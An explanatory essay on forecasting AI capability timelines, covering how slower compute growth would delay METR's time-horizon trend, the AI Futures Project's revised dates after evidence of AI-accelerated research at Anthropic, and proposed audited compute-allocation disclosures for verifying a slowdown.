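To predict when AI will reach a given capability if compute growth slows, a forecaster needs to know how much capability depends on compute. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) study METR's time horizon, the length of software task that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. From 2019 to 2025, this horizon doubled about every seven months.

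In their model, extra compute helps in two ways. It lets developers train larger models, and it lets them run more experiments to find better algorithms. They conclude that

growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of research compute

where c is a constant. If compute growth halves, the time horizon takes 14 months to double instead of seven.

They checked part of this on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within a family share the same algorithms but use different amounts of compute. The time horizon rose with compute at a similar rate in both families, though they don't consider two families decisive evidence.

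A forecast based on OpenAI's 2025 spending projections has AI completing one-month tasks half the time in 2033, compared with 2029 if compute had kept growing at its old rate. For 80% reliability, the slowdown in compute growth causes a seven-year delay. These dates now look late, because METR estimates that Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate. The rule that AI progress slows in proportion to growth in research compute is still useful for judging how much a slowdown would matter. If research compute grew threefold a year instead of fourfold, the length of tasks AI can complete would double about every nine months instead of every seven.

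This calculation doesn't include rivals. Whitfill and colleagues take OpenAI's spending plan as given, so if competition from Google or Anthropic increased that planned spending, the dates would be later without those rivals. They also assume that AI can't greatly speed up its own development without more compute. If that is wrong, the dates would be earlier, and chip supply would limit the pace less.

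### The AI Futures Project's dates

The AI Futures Project thinks AI has already begun to speed up its own development. Its forecasts use several milestones. An automated coder is AI good enough that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher is good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. A later milestone is AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks.

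*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August, gave median dates for the arrival of the automated coder: January 2030 for Lifland, November 2027 for Kokotajlo and January 2029 for Halstead. By November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all thought that even the superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They put the chance of AI that beats top experts before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

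The main reason for the change was METR's report on Anthropic. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration there, and Lifland and colleagues convert this estimate into a 1.7-fold increase in the speed of progress. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of such a large increase by November. They then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

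| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| **Full model, restricted to cases that match METR's estimate** | February 2027 |
| **Recent growth in AI's judgement about research** | July or September 2027 |
| **Growth in AI's effect on research for each gain in capability** | July or December 2027 |
| **Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated** | Late 2027 |
| **Speed-up that developers' own staff report** | Mid-2028 |

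The forecasts assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown", and none of these methods models how companies react to one another. The AI Futures Project adopted a similar condition in August, saying that its dates now assume development as fast as is technically feasible. Before that, its forecasters had not been clear about whether they were allowing for government action, and some had assumed there would be none.

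Assuming no slowdown makes sense if the aim is to warn people what could happen without one. But estimating the actual chance requires accounting for the probability of a slowdown, which depends on why developers are moving fast. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of AI that beats top experts before 2028 is 50% without a slowdown and 5% with one. The overall chance is then about 46% if the probability of a slowdown is 10%, and about 28% if it is 50%.

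A forecaster who thinks developers race mainly because they fear one another would greatly raise the estimated chance of a slowdown once governments or companies could verify it, while one who thinks developers mainly want the income would raise it less. If Larsen and Dean are right about their 15% limit, the limit would move a forecast of late 2027 to late 2028. Losing a rival could also change the forecast, since in Gan's model it adds almost ten months to the time between the automated coder and AI that beats top experts.

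The group states its assumptions about inputs more explicitly. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) allows that limits on chips, investment, staff or energy may slow progress, but in most of its simulations better software accounts for most of the progress towards AGI. It also reports that GATE, whose planner has no rivals, predicts AGI in 2034 with its median settings. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo still expected that, before accounting for help from AI, slower growth in training compute and human labour would delay progress.

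The more compute AI researchers need for their experiments, the more a chip shortage would delay the newer forecast dates. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that more compute for experiments probably explains part of Anthropic's acceleration. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling in speed, it contributes a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7. If it accounts for half, the factor is about 1.4, and more of the acceleration depends on compute continuing to grow, so a shortage would slow it more.

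Tadepalli also doubts that a superhuman AI researcher would quickly lead to AI that beats experts at everything, because developers may need data from fields outside AI research. The need for this data could delay the second milestone by years without delaying the first, regardless of why developers are racing.

Lifland changed his forecast dates by more than two years in under three months because of evidence about AI's contribution to research. That change is larger than the one-year delay Larsen and Dean expect from their limit. A forecaster who is right about rivalry and supply could therefore still get the date badly wrong by misjudging AI's contribution.

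### What would tell the explanations apart

Several observations would help, most of which need data that companies don't publish:

- **A leading developer fails or falls far behind.** If the others cut their chip orders while their own customers keep buying, they had been building partly because of it. Checking this would require dated orders and cancellations, as well as sales.
- **Memory and chips become easier to get.** Developers who were only short of supply should buy what they already wanted and then stop. Those who respond to one another should want still more as their rivals receive more. This needs chip quantities, rental prices and delivery times, because total spending mixes quantity with price.
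- **A developer pauses for an internal reason, as OpenAI did in 2026.** If the others change how much compute they use for research within weeks, they are probably reacting. This needs figures at least every two weeks.
- **A verified limit stops everyone from training a model that customers would pay for.** Developers who mainly feared their rivals should accept it once they trust the checks, while those who wanted the income should keep asking for a looser limit. This needs audited compute figures and a record of what companies ask governments for.
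- **A new model earns less than it cost to train.** If developers quickly train a more expensive successor, they may be racing for a prize other than income from customers. This needs costs and revenue for each model.
- **A rival releases a strong model.** If other developers then spend less time testing models they have already finished, competition is probably reducing their safety effort. This needs the date they finished training and the amount of testing they did before release.

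Disclosures proposed by the AI Futures Project could provide some of this information. Lifland (2026) proposes in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that companies report how they divide their compute among AI research, safety research and customers, and that independent auditors check the reports. Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest, in a fuller version of the plan, a report every two weeks that includes an estimated error rate and describes a random sample of the projects that the company says don't make AI more capable.

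Lifland warns that if developers delay training runs but keep improving their algorithms, they build up a "software overhang" and may advance suddenly when training resumes. An outsider who knew only that training had stopped would then overestimate how long the pause would delay progress. Reports on all research compute would show whether work on algorithms had also slowed.

A company could still hide chips or label research as something else. Dean and Larsen think their basic method isn't reliable enough to verify a slowdown, but that extra checks could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. In Gan's example, a company responds to a rival's restraint by cutting the share of its compute used for research by between 4 and 15 percentage points. The extra checks would be accurate enough to detect the largest cut, but perhaps not the smallest.
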